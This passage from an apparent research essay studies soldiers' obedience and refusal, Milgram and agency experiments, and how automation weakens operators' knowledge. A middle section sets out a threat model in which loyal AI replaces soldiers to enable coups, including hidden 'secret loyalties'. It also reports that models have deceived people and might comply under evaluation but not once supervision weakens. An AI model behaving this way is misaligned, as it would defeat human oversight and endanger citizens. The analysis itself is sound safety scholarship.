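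The surviving accounts can also be hard to interpret. The one American casualty at My Lai was a soldier who shot himself in the foot. According to American Heritage, Ronald Ridenhour, the veteran whose letter prompted the Army's investigation, had heard that the man did it to escape the slaughter. The Peers inquiry recorded that the soldier had been trying to clear a jammed pistol. If Ridenhour's information was right, the official history lists a refusal as an accident.

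Famous refusals may also be exaggerated as they are retold. Digital History, a teaching website, describes Maples refusing to shoot even when his commanding officer aimed a weapon at him. The excerpt from his testimony on the Famous Trials website does not mention this, and Time's *My Lai* reported that under cross-examination he conceded that Calley had not ordered him to fire. In 2011 many news reports credited General Rachid Ammar with refusing to let the Tunisian army shoot protesters. Researchers have since questioned whether anyone gave him such an order.

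These problems make it impossible to calculate how often soldiers refuse. Someone who studied only famous dissenters, such as Thompson or Stanislav Petrov (the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983), would learn little about people who faced similar choices and complied. Although the numbers are tiny, Rufeisen's recollection of Mir is valuable because he counted the policemen who took part as well as those who stayed away.

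### If machines replaced the soldiers

However rare refusal is, a ruler who needs thousands of people to carry out an illegal order has to allow for it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that AI could remove this check. Their report is about future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Its argument about soldiers has five steps:

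1. Nobody can seize or hold power alone. Even dictators, as the summary *AI-enabled coups* points out, rely on other people.
2. Some of those people may refuse to help, and the risk that they will deters or defeats some attempts.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, including the work of soldiers.
4. Developers or leaders could make these systems loyal to one person or a small group, either openly or through secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
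5. Governments may deploy such systems before they have adequate safeguards, because they fear falling behind their rivals.

If all five are true, a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could stage a coup without the people who might once have stopped it.

Józefów and My Lai count against the second step, because most of the men there obeyed. But a fairly weak check on each person can add up to a strong one. Suppose a plot needs ten battalion commanders, and each would join it with a probability of 80 per cent, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all ten join is

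*0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11*

or about 11 per cent. In reality commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true figure could be much higher. Soldiers may also be more reluctant to turn on their own government or neighbours than on people whom they have learned to regard as enemies. A fleet of drones running one program would behave differently from ten commanders, since every copy would probably accept the order or every copy would refuse it.

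Another objection is that soldiers are the people who usually carry out coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010. About half succeeded, and armed forces were involved in most of the attempts. An army of machines would have no ambitious officers, so a president who feared his officers might reasonably see it as a protection, and so might his voters. But it would not protect the voters against the president, or either of them against an engineer who had secretly altered the software.

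The fourth and fifth steps are harder to judge from history, because no government has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines. Today's drones still need people to maintain, arm and transport them, and those people could refuse. The danger would grow as machines took over that work too.

### Machines built to refuse

One proposed safeguard is to give AI systems something like a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws, including when the person in charge orders them to break the law. The agents would have legal duties without being legal persons with rights of their own. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this to the state and argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before entrusting them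 with public power.

A machine of this kind would lack some of the motives that kept men shooting at Józefów, such as the fear of looking cowardly to their comrades or of losing a promotion. Engineers could also give it thousands of simulated illegal orders before deployment, which an army could not do with a lieutenant.

However, passing such tests might be weak evidence that an agent will keep following the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that research on AI alignment undermines the assumption that developers can make AI comply with the law durably. In experiments, some models have deceived people or broken explicit prohibitions, so an agent might comply during evaluation and behave differently once supervision weakened. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology only "plausibly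 desirable".

The agent would also depend on what people told it, as Karl Neumann did when he torpedoed the *Dover Castle*. Plotters could tell it that terrorists had seized parliament, or show it a legal opinion that the election was void. If it refused only manifestly unlawful orders, it might well obey the plotters. If it refused whenever the law was in doubt, it could fail to defend a legitimate government in a real emergency.

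Whoever decides which orders the machine should refuse would have a good deal of power over the armed forces. The White House requires AI systems to respect the chain of command but does not specify what a system should do when an illegal order comes from the top. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying systems for critical functions from several independent suppliers. A plotter would then have to corrupt more than one system, much as earlier plotters had to win over more than one battalion.

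## Laboratory studies of people acting under orders

Psychologists can vary one detail at a time, such as whether people see their victims or receive orders in person, and measure how many refuse. Historians cannot find out how many of Major Trapp's men would have refused if they had never seen their victims, or if he had given the order over a field telephone. However, experiments can only involve harms far milder than those soldiers inflict.

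### Milgram and his critics

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited men for what he said was a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give another volunteer an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch at a time from 15 volts to 450. The other volunteer was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version, 65 per cent of participants continued to the last switch, although the actor protested from the next room.

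Obedience fell to 40 per cent when the actor sat in the same room as the participant, and to 30 per cent when the participant had to hold the actor's hand on a shock plate. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the highest voltage. His absence left them with practical discretion, and some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were raising the voltage.

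Milgram thought that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of another person's wishes. This is close to the executor hypothesis. But his experimenter had no power to punish anyone, and some participants suspected a trick. Using Milgram's own records, Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that participants who doubted the shocks were real tended to go further. The 65 per cent therefore probably includes men who thought they were hurting nobody.

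The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a different explanation, which they call engaged followership. They argue that participants obeyed because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose, and that those who identified with the victim refused. They point to the last of the experimenter's scripted prompts, "You have no other choice, you must go on", which was the most like an order. In a partial replication by Jerry Burger, nobody who heard it continued. However, participants heard it only after resisting three milder prompts, so they may already have decided to stop.

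Haslam and Reicher also asked social psychologists and first-year psychology students to read descriptions of the variants of Milgram's experiment and judge how much each would make participants identify with the experimenter. Obedience was higher in the variants where the judges expected more identification. But the judges had not taken part in the experiments, and the psychologists may have remembered the results.

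Le and Caspar (2026), in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, tested the idea of engaged followership on 70 people in Ghent, using real but mild shocks. Participants rated statements such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter". The half who identified more with the experimenter refused about as many orders to give a shock as the half who identified less. This counts against a simple version of the idea, though feeling close to a researcher is different from believing in her research.

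In Milgram's account, obedient people have stopped judging the act, whereas Haslam and Reicher argue that they have judged it and accepted its purpose, as lieutenants are expected to do under mission command. A soldier who has accepted the purpose of a criminal order may use a great deal of initiative in carrying it out.

### Measuring the sense of agency

People who have just hurt a stranger have a reason to say they had no choice, so experimenters measure their sense of agency indirectly. The measure they use is intentional binding, the tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it was.

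In a typical trial, a participant presses a key and hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, then estimates the delay as a number between 1 and 1,000. People usually give shorter estimates when they chose to press the key than when something else moved their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls the hand. According to *The Forward Model*, this happens because people perceive a chosen action as later than it was and its result as earlier.

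Suppose a participant judges a 500-millisecond delay to be 400 milliseconds after choosing to press the key, and 460 after obeying an order to press it. Experimenters treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, so they would conclude that the order had weakened hers. She probably does not know what a short estimate implies, so she can hardly adjust it to avoid blame.

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues used this measure to study harmful orders. In their first experiment, 60 female students in London worked in pairs and took turns as agent and victim. In some pairs, the agent could take five pence from the victim on each trial. In others, she could earn five pence by giving the victim a painful electric shock. The agent made her own decision on 60 trials, and on another 60 an experimenter stood beside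 her and told her which key to press.

The average estimate was 370 milliseconds under free choice and 437 under orders. Estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in a control condition where the experimenter pressed the agent's finger down on the key. Orders to spare the victim lengthened the estimates about as much as orders to harm her, so the effect seems to come from taking orders in general and not from doing harm.

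A second experiment, with 20 women in Brussels, gave similar averages of 366 and 425 milliseconds. Caspar and colleagues also recorded the N1, a negative dip in the brain's electrical activity roughly a tenth of a second after a sound. It averaged −10.7 microvolts under free choice and −8.2 under orders. They interpreted the smaller dip as a sign that the brain processes the results of ordered actions less fully.

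These women rated their own responsibility at 87 per cent when they chose freely, 35 per cent when they obeyed an order and 18 per cent when the experimenter moved their finger. Their interval estimates showed no such difference between obeying and being moved. Caspar and colleagues do not think that a weaker sense of agency excuses a crime, and the legal tests for superior orders do not depend on how the act felt.

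In the London experiment, free choice always came before orders, and a victim could take revenge when she became the agent. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, removed both weaknesses in an online version at Utrecht University. Participants were always agents, heard recorded orders and took money from a victim who was secretly part of the study. Some began with free choice and others with orders. Time estimates averaged 348 milliseconds under free choice and 370 under orders, whichever came first. The effect remained, at about a third of its original size, but the researchers did not check whether participants believed the victim was real.

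In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) found that the weaker sense of agency in people following orders was not simply due to hearing an extra instruction. People who gave orders also had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose and acted for themselves. If this applies outside the laboratory, the officer who orders an attack and the soldier who carries it out may both have a weaker sense of having caused it.

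### Agency or causation

Psychologists disagree about whether intentional binding measures agency. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* notes recent work suggesting that the link between binding and agency may be only indirect. A rival explanation is that people perceive the interval between any two events as shorter if they believe that one caused the other. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that this happened even when a machine pressed the key. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found about as much binding in people who only watched a virtual hand press a button as in people who pressed it themselves.

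Those who think binding measures agency can reply that, in the experiments on orders, the key caused the tone in the same way whether or not the participant was free to choose, so an order should have made no difference if binding depended only on causation. A critic might answer that participants under orders see the experimenter as the real cause and their key press as an intermediate step. That would still be an interesting result, because people who see their superior as the cause of their actions are close to Milgram's description.

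A difference of 20 or 60 milliseconds does not measure how much responsibility someone felt. All the participants under orders could have pressed the other key, however little agency they felt.

### Belgian cadets, officers and privates

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) gave the shock task to members of the Belgian armed forces, who have to take orders more often than students do. All the participants were men, and they again took turns as agent and victim. The agent earned €0.05 for each shock he gave. He chose whether to give a shock on 60 trials and received orders on another 60, half of which were to give a shock.

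Study 1 compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students. A captain in uniform gave the orders to about half of each group, and a scientist in civilian clothes gave them to the rest. Who gave the orders made no difference to the results, even among the cadets.

Some people habitually give longer estimates than others, so Caspar and colleagues standardised the estimates. They subtracted each man's average from each of his estimates and divided the result by his standard deviation, a measure of how much his estimates varied. A negative score means that his estimate of an interval was shorter than his average, which they took as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

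The civilians averaged −0.17 under free choice and 0.11 under orders, an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.61, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect. The cadets averaged −0.03 under free choice, and their score under orders was not significantly different. A Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference among the cadets by about four to one. However, orders reduced the size of the N1 in both groups, from an average of −9.2 microvolts to −7.1.

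In Study 2, a captain tested 28 other junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The seniors had about five years of officer training and had reached the rank of lieutenant. The privates had served for about as long, but the army had put less emphasis on their accountability.

| Group in Study 2 | Did orders lengthen interval estimates? | N1 under free choice (microvolts) | N1 under orders (microvolts) |
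|---|---|---|---|
| Junior cadets | No significant difference | −10.3 | −7.7 |
| Senior cadets | Yes (*d* = 0.60) | −10.9 | −10.7 |
| Privates | No significant difference | −7.8 | −6.9 |

The evidence that orders affected the three groups' interval estimates differently is fairly weak (p ≈ 0.04), and the equivalent result for the N1 brain response narrowly missed statistical significance. Among junior cadets, orders weakened the N1 but did not change the interval estimates. Among seniors, orders changed the estimates but did not weaken the N1, so the two measures are unlikely to both reflect a single sense of agency.

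Caspar and colleagues suggest that people who regularly take orders come to experience their free choices much as they experience following orders, so privates and junior cadets have a weak sense of agency even when they choose freely. They also suggest that officer training reverses this effect.

The standardised scores cannot establish that, because they compare each man only with himself. Suppose one private judges every 500-millisecond delay to last 300, whether or not he is under orders, and another always judges it to last 450. Both would score zero in both conditions, although the first shows strong binding and the second weak. The privates might therefore have felt little agency throughout, which would support the executor hypothesis, or they might have kept a strong sense of agency while obeying, which would not.

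### Whether training caused the difference

Caspar and colleagues compared different people at different stages of their careers, rather than following the same people as they learned, and they call their conclusions about training tentative. The press release from their centre was nonetheless headlined *Military members can learn to strengthen their sense of agency*.

The timing of Study 1 makes it hard to attribute the cadets' results to training. The researchers tested the cadets at the very beginning of their course, partly so that the two men in each pair would not know each other well. Either training affected the cadets very quickly, or they already differed from the civilians when they arrived.

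Caspar and colleagues checked whether the cadets and civilians had already differed before the cadets joined the military. The cadets seemed less impulsive than the civilians and more favourable to social hierarchy, but neither trait predicted how orders affected a man's estimates. The civilians' results also did not depend on how well they thought military life would suit them. These findings make prior differences a less likely explanation, but a few questionnaires cannot rule them out. The cadets were also about three years younger on average, and each group did the task at its own institution.

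The comparison between privates and seniors has a similar weakness. The seniors had master's degrees, while the army required only an elementary school certificate from privates, and the N1 tends to be stronger in people with more education. Caspar and colleagues reply that junior cadets and seniors had similar brain responses when they chose freely, despite five years' difference in education. This is reasonable evidence that a degree does not explain the result, but it is weaker evidence about the privates, because even the junior cadets had qualified for university-level study.

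Dropout is unlikely to explain why senior cadets had a stronger average sense of agency. Caspar and colleagues checked which of the junior cadets from both studies later left. Those who stayed had shown a weaker sense of agency on the binding measure, and weaker brain responses, than those who left. Dropout should therefore have lowered the seniors' average.

This answers the suggestion that dropouts explain the seniors' results, but it complicates the claim about obedience. If those who stay in the army are the ones who already responded this way, the privates' results could reflect who stayed rather than the effect of service. The check also cannot explain why some young men apply to become officers and others enlist as privates. Testing the same people when they join, a year later and after five years would separate these explanations much better. Cobb and colleagues tracked American recruits'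 attitudes in this way, but only during basic training.

The study also could not show whether a stronger sense of agency helps soldiers refuse an unlawful order, because hardly anyone disobeyed. Emilie Caspar, the study's first author, recalls in *What it is like to work with the military for an experiment?* that she and Salvatore Lo Bue, a Belgian major, applied unsuccessfully for funding to study disobedience to unlawful orders. She also remembers that giving orders to privates on call who had brought their assault rifles to the session made her feel that she was not the one with "the real power in the room".

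### Cadets in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) gave officer cadets and civilians a similar task in a brain scanner. Orders weakened binding overall, and the related brain activity did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers concluded that people's daily environment has little influence on how the brain handles such decisions.

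That conclusion is too strong for a study of 19 cadets and 24 civilians, the numbers given in Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. A simple comparison of averages between groups that small would reliably detect only differences of almost 0.9 standard deviations or more. The difference between cadets and civilians under free choice in 2020 was 0.66.

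The scanner study is easier to reconcile with the 2020 results for senior cadets, whose estimates changed under orders, than with those for first-years, whose estimates did not. The scanner study included no privates, and Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, wondered whether the results would differ for "a mere executant".

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, finally obtained enough refusals to study. In pilot sessions, nobody disobeyed in the scanner, because participants thought refusing would spoil the research, as Haslam and Reicher's account would predict. The researchers therefore began telling participants, "you are not obliged to follow my instructions", and adding that the decision was ultimately theirs.

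One study compared 53 third- and fourth-year officer cadets with 56 civilians tested earlier. Each person did the task twice, and each time received 80 orders to give a shock and 40 orders not to. Every cadet refused to give a shock at least once, and six refused more than 90 per cent of the time. On average, however, cadets refused less often than civilians. Cadets also followed orders not to give a shock more closely. Five civilians gave many shocks when the experimenter had told them not to, but no cadet did this regularly.

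Training is one possible reason, and who received the money is another. Civilians kept the €0.05 they earned for each shock. Cadets could not earn extra pay during working hours, so their earnings went to a charity or similar organisation of their choice. Cadets who obeyed slightly hurt a stranger but also raised money for a good cause, which may have made obedience easier to justify.

Cadets who refused orders more often also reported feeling worse and sorrier about giving shocks, and this link was stronger than among civilians. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that cadets needed an emotional reason to refuse as well as a moral one. Refusing could also have influenced what people reported, since those who had refused many orders may have described their feelings to match their conduct.

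The binding results are less clear. Cadets seemed to have a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they refused, but this difference appeared with only one of the two ways of scoring the estimates, and the Bayesian tests did not support it. The more often cadets refused, the stronger their binding was overall. In a Ghent study, Le and Caspar found that participants who identified little with the experimenter showed stronger binding when they refused to give a shock than when they obeyed. Participants who identified with her more showed no such difference.

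The researchers gave participants delegated discretion by telling them that they did not have to obey, much as Major Trapp did with his men at Józefów. The cadets used it far more readily than Trapp's men did. But each cadet decided alone, and refusing did not mean that a comrade had to give the shock instead.

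## How automation reduces what an operator knows

The cadets in the shock experiments knew what each key would do and who would feel the shock. An operator who works through a computer often knows much less about her choice. Software determines which objects reach her screen, she watches work that she might once have done herself, and she may have only seconds to take over. This can happen without any change to her orders, so she formally keeps the same discretion while having less and less to base a decision on.

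### Four functions in an air-defence system

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a scheme for choosing what to automate and how far. They divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In air defence, the division might look like this:

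| Function | What the machine can do | What the operator may no longer know |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Discard some radar returns and turn others into tracks | Which objects it discarded |
| Analysing information | Combine speed, height and identification signals into a label such as "hostile" | Why the track has that label, and how strong the evidence is |
| Deciding | Rank the threats and recommend one to engage | What the alternatives were |
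| Acting | Assign a launcher and fire | Whether anything changed just before the launch |

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for American air-defence commanders, reproduces Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale for decisions. At level 4, the computer suggests one action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6, it gives her a limited time to veto it. At level 10, it acts without regard to her.

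Suppose an army moves the lieutenant's battery from level 6 to level 5, so that she must approve every launch. She gains authority over the third function, but the first two are as automated as before.

She could hardly perform those two functions herself. Hawley and colleagues describe how anti-aircraft gun crews once found targets by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. By the 1970s a computer called Missile Minder was recommending which unit should engage which threat, and in the 1980s the Patriot system built some of that logic into the weapon. Hawley and colleagues consider modern air defence too fast and complex to run without such help, so armies have to decide which functions to automate and how.

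### What the filter removes

Every radar picks up birds, weather and other clutter, and a filter that removes too little of it would overwhelm the operator. A stricter filter also removes more of the objects she needs to see. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, General Glen VanHerck, who commanded North America's air defences, said that radars had been filtering out slow objects. His command adjusted the filters and began to detect more small objects. American fighters shot down three unidentified objects in three days. President Joe Biden later said they were most likely private or research balloons. The looser filters had apparently also shown operators more harmless objects.

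### Hidden uncertainty and old data

A label can hide how uncertain a classification is. Suppose the software labels a track "hostile" once it calculates an 80 per cent probability that the aircraft is an enemy. A track at 81 per cent then looks the same as one at 99 per cent. If the probabilities are accurate, about 19 of every 100 tracks at 81 per cent are not hostile, compared with one in 100 at 99 per cent. An operator with time to check only one of the two tracks might choose the first if she saw the figures, but the label alone gives her no reason to choose either.

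Displays can also hide how old their data is. If a link fails and the screen keeps showing the last known position, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will be 10 kilometres from its symbol after 40 seconds. Databases go out of date more slowly, but the results can be just as bad. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address, which it had left three years before the bombing. Checking the same databases again would have made the planners more confident without revealing the mistake.

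Automatic control can hide a fault in the machine. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a controller that keeps correcting for a growing problem also keeps the readings normal, so the operator may see no trend until the problem is beyond control. People often get gradually worse at a task before they fail, which gives their colleagues some warning. Bainbridge thought designers should instead make automatic systems fail obviously, because a gradual decline is hard to notice on a display.

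### Watching and doing

People seem to understand a situation less well when they only watch a machine deal with it, even if every relevant fact is on the screen. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Students made decisions in a navigation task, either alone or with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Those with the system received recommendations, approved its choice, could veto its choice, or had no part in the decision. The system then failed, and they had to carry on without it.

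After the automation failed, participants who had been using full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They also had lower situation awareness: they noticed the basic facts about as well as the others, but were worse at understanding what those facts meant, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

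Asking operators whether they had seen the data would therefore not reveal the problem. But the students had no other task to use the effort they saved on, whereas a battery crew has plenty of other work.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), twelve pilots with an average of 1,183 flying hours followed a flight path in a simulator while watching five lights and four gauges for abnormal readings. They also had to find targets on the ground, identify each as a cube, sphere or pyramid, and release the matching weapon. The computer did none of the targeting in some trials and all of it in others. In a third kind of trial, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot released the weapon.

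Hancock had expected full automation to help pilots most with their remaining tasks. Instead, they responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept control of the weapon, even though they had more to do. One explanation is that full automation gave them a less obvious task, watching the computer work without taking part, because Hancock had told them they would have to report how many targets it had destroyed correctly. That instruction may have produced some of the difference, but it resembles what armies expect of an operator who answers for an automatic weapon. With only twelve pilots and six-minute trials, the experiment is more useful as a warning against automating everything possible than as a measure of how much doing so slows operators.

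### The tasks left to people

Bainbridge, writing mainly about industrial plants, explained why such harms might be greatest when the operator matters most. Designers who regard people as unreliable try to remove them from the system, she argued, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator is usually left to watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual because the situation is abnormal, but the operator has had less practice because the machine has been doing the work.

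Bainbridge described how skilled plant operators move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. A skilled operator who spends months monitoring an automated process may become a beginner again. When she takes over and sees a strange reading, she may not know whether the plant is faulty or she has just made a mistake. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

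Aviation provides some good evidence of skill loss. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, list skill decay among the risks of autonomous systems and cite a 2016 study of airline pilots by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann. In that study, 126 pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator, and recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total flying experience did. By analogy, a sergeant with fifteen years in air defence may do the computer's work poorly if she has only monitored it for the last five.

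Someone taking over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. This helped them form predictions and plans, which they could not do from a single glance at the instruments. A lieutenant who takes over with 200 seconds left has to decide without most of this preparation.

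Operators also struggle to stay attentive when little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators were missing submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour but still detected most of them. Bainbridge therefore went too far in concluding that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for longer than half an hour when very little happens. Even so, a small decline could be serious if an operator misses an incoming missile. Giving operators a log to fill in may not help because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

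Reliable machines do not always make people look away. Research is mixed on whether drivers look away from the road more often in cars that steer and control their own speed under the driver's supervision, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that drivers looked away much more often.

Bainbridge argued that operators have an impossible task when they are asked to check a computer's decisions. An organisation installs the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster, but then asks a person to confirm that it is working correctly. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time, so she can only judge whether the answer seems acceptable. Bainbridge asked how human judgment could determine which of the computer's decisions to accept if that judgment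 was too poor to make the decisions in the first place.

Operators can sometimes check a computer's answer, because an answer can be easier to check than to produce. A lieutenant who could not calculate an interception course in her head might still recognise that the computer has selected the 9.40 flight to Athens as a target. She would need information that the computer did not use or did not interpret correctly, such as a timetable, a telephone call or a separate picture.

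### Two reviewers

An invented example shows how much an independent source of information might be worth. Software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong. Two equally conscientious reviewers examine the full list, and each has authority to reject any target. One has independent imagery of every target, while the other sees only the machine's summary. Each wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 correct recommendations.

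| | Reviewer with independent imagery | Reviewer with the machine's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 70 | 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Total approved | 885 | 945 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 30 | 90 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 3.4% | 9.5% |

Without a reviewer, 10 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong. The reviewer with the summary reduces this by only half a percentage point. An official could truthfully say that a human had approved every target on either list.

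Their approval rates, 88.5 and 94.5 per cent, look similar. The second reviewer may be exercising as much judgment as the summary allows, though someone who saw only those figures might think that she was slightly less strict or that training had taught her to obey the machine. If she rejected seven times as many errors after receiving the imagery, this would support the redirection hypothesis, because her permission and training would not have changed.

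She may also learn from experience to stop objecting. Of her 55 rejections, 45 were mistakes. If engineers improve the software so that only 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and she still rejects 10 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones, she will reject two wrong recommendations and 49 right ones. If her commander reviews those decisions, the operator will find that she was mistaken about 96 per cent of the time when she overruled the machine, and she might sensibly decide to trust it more. Psychologists have measured how far cadets and civilians follow wrong advice from a machine, a tendency they call automation bias, but she could end up approving nearly everything without any such bias.

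The imagery is useful only if she has time to study it. At five minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take her more than 83 hours. If she has to finish them all in one eight-hour shift, she has less than 29 seconds for each and may just read the summary, like her colleague. The imagery must also be independent, because pictures that the same software selected to illustrate its recommendation may repeat the error that produced it.

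### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis combining the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve results while the machine worked and make them worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by result, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

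| Measure | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the prediction, but the evidence for the benefits is much stronger than the evidence for the drawbacks. Of the eleven experiments on situation awareness, only five found that it fell, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Onnasch and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. On ordinary two-sided tests, neither the fall in situation awareness nor the poorer performance after a breakdown would be statistically significant. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had some of the strongest negative results in the group, with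 a correlation of −0.84 on both measures.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose or carried out an action. For an air-defence crew, this is the difference between a computer that labels a track hostile and one that recommends firing at it. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. However, the −0.90 figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both by members of the same research group, because the others did not test a complete breakdown.

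Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full nuclear plant simulator, and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was not a proper test of their claim. They have since accepted that their original analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Military crews are closer to the nuclear operators than to the students in training and experience, so armies should be cautious about applying the students' results to them. However, nuclear operators regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators, and a conscript crew might not.

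### Evidence from newer AI

Those experiments used fairly simple automation, but studies of newer AI systems have also found that people can lose knowledge or skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. About half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted programmers averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant had not made its users significantly faster. Those who asked it to explain ideas generally scored higher than those who had it write the code, which resembles the difference Endsley and Kiris found between active and passive work.

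The evidence on experienced professionals is less conclusive. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. They may have come to rely on the computer to direct their attention. However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

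Neither study involved a machine that suddenly failed during a dangerous task, so they provide better evidence about learning and skill decay than about the out-of-the-loop problem. Better AI might reduce how often people have to take over, but it would also give them fewer chances to practise, and the cases left for them would probably be more unusual.

### When automation improves awareness

An overloaded operator may know very little about any of the tracks on her screen. Automation can then help her understand the situation by taking over some of the work. Bainbridge reviewed studies that support this. Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse found that an autopilot led pilots to plan in more depth during an aircraft emergency, presumably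 because they no longer had to fly at the same time. But in abnormal weather or similar conditions outside the aircraft, the autopilot dealt with the problem itself and pilots planned less.

This suggests automating routine work that takes attention away from judgment, while keeping the operator working on the problem she has to judge. For the lieutenant, software might calculate interception courses, monitor the launchers and pass on routine reports while she investigates the unidentified track. Hancock's results support leaving her to release the weapon as well.

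Experiments do not agree on exactly which functions should be left to people. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people performed a changing control task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. Their situation awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, a function that Onnasch and colleagues advised leaving partly to people. But they recovered less well from failures if the computer had also been carrying out the actions.

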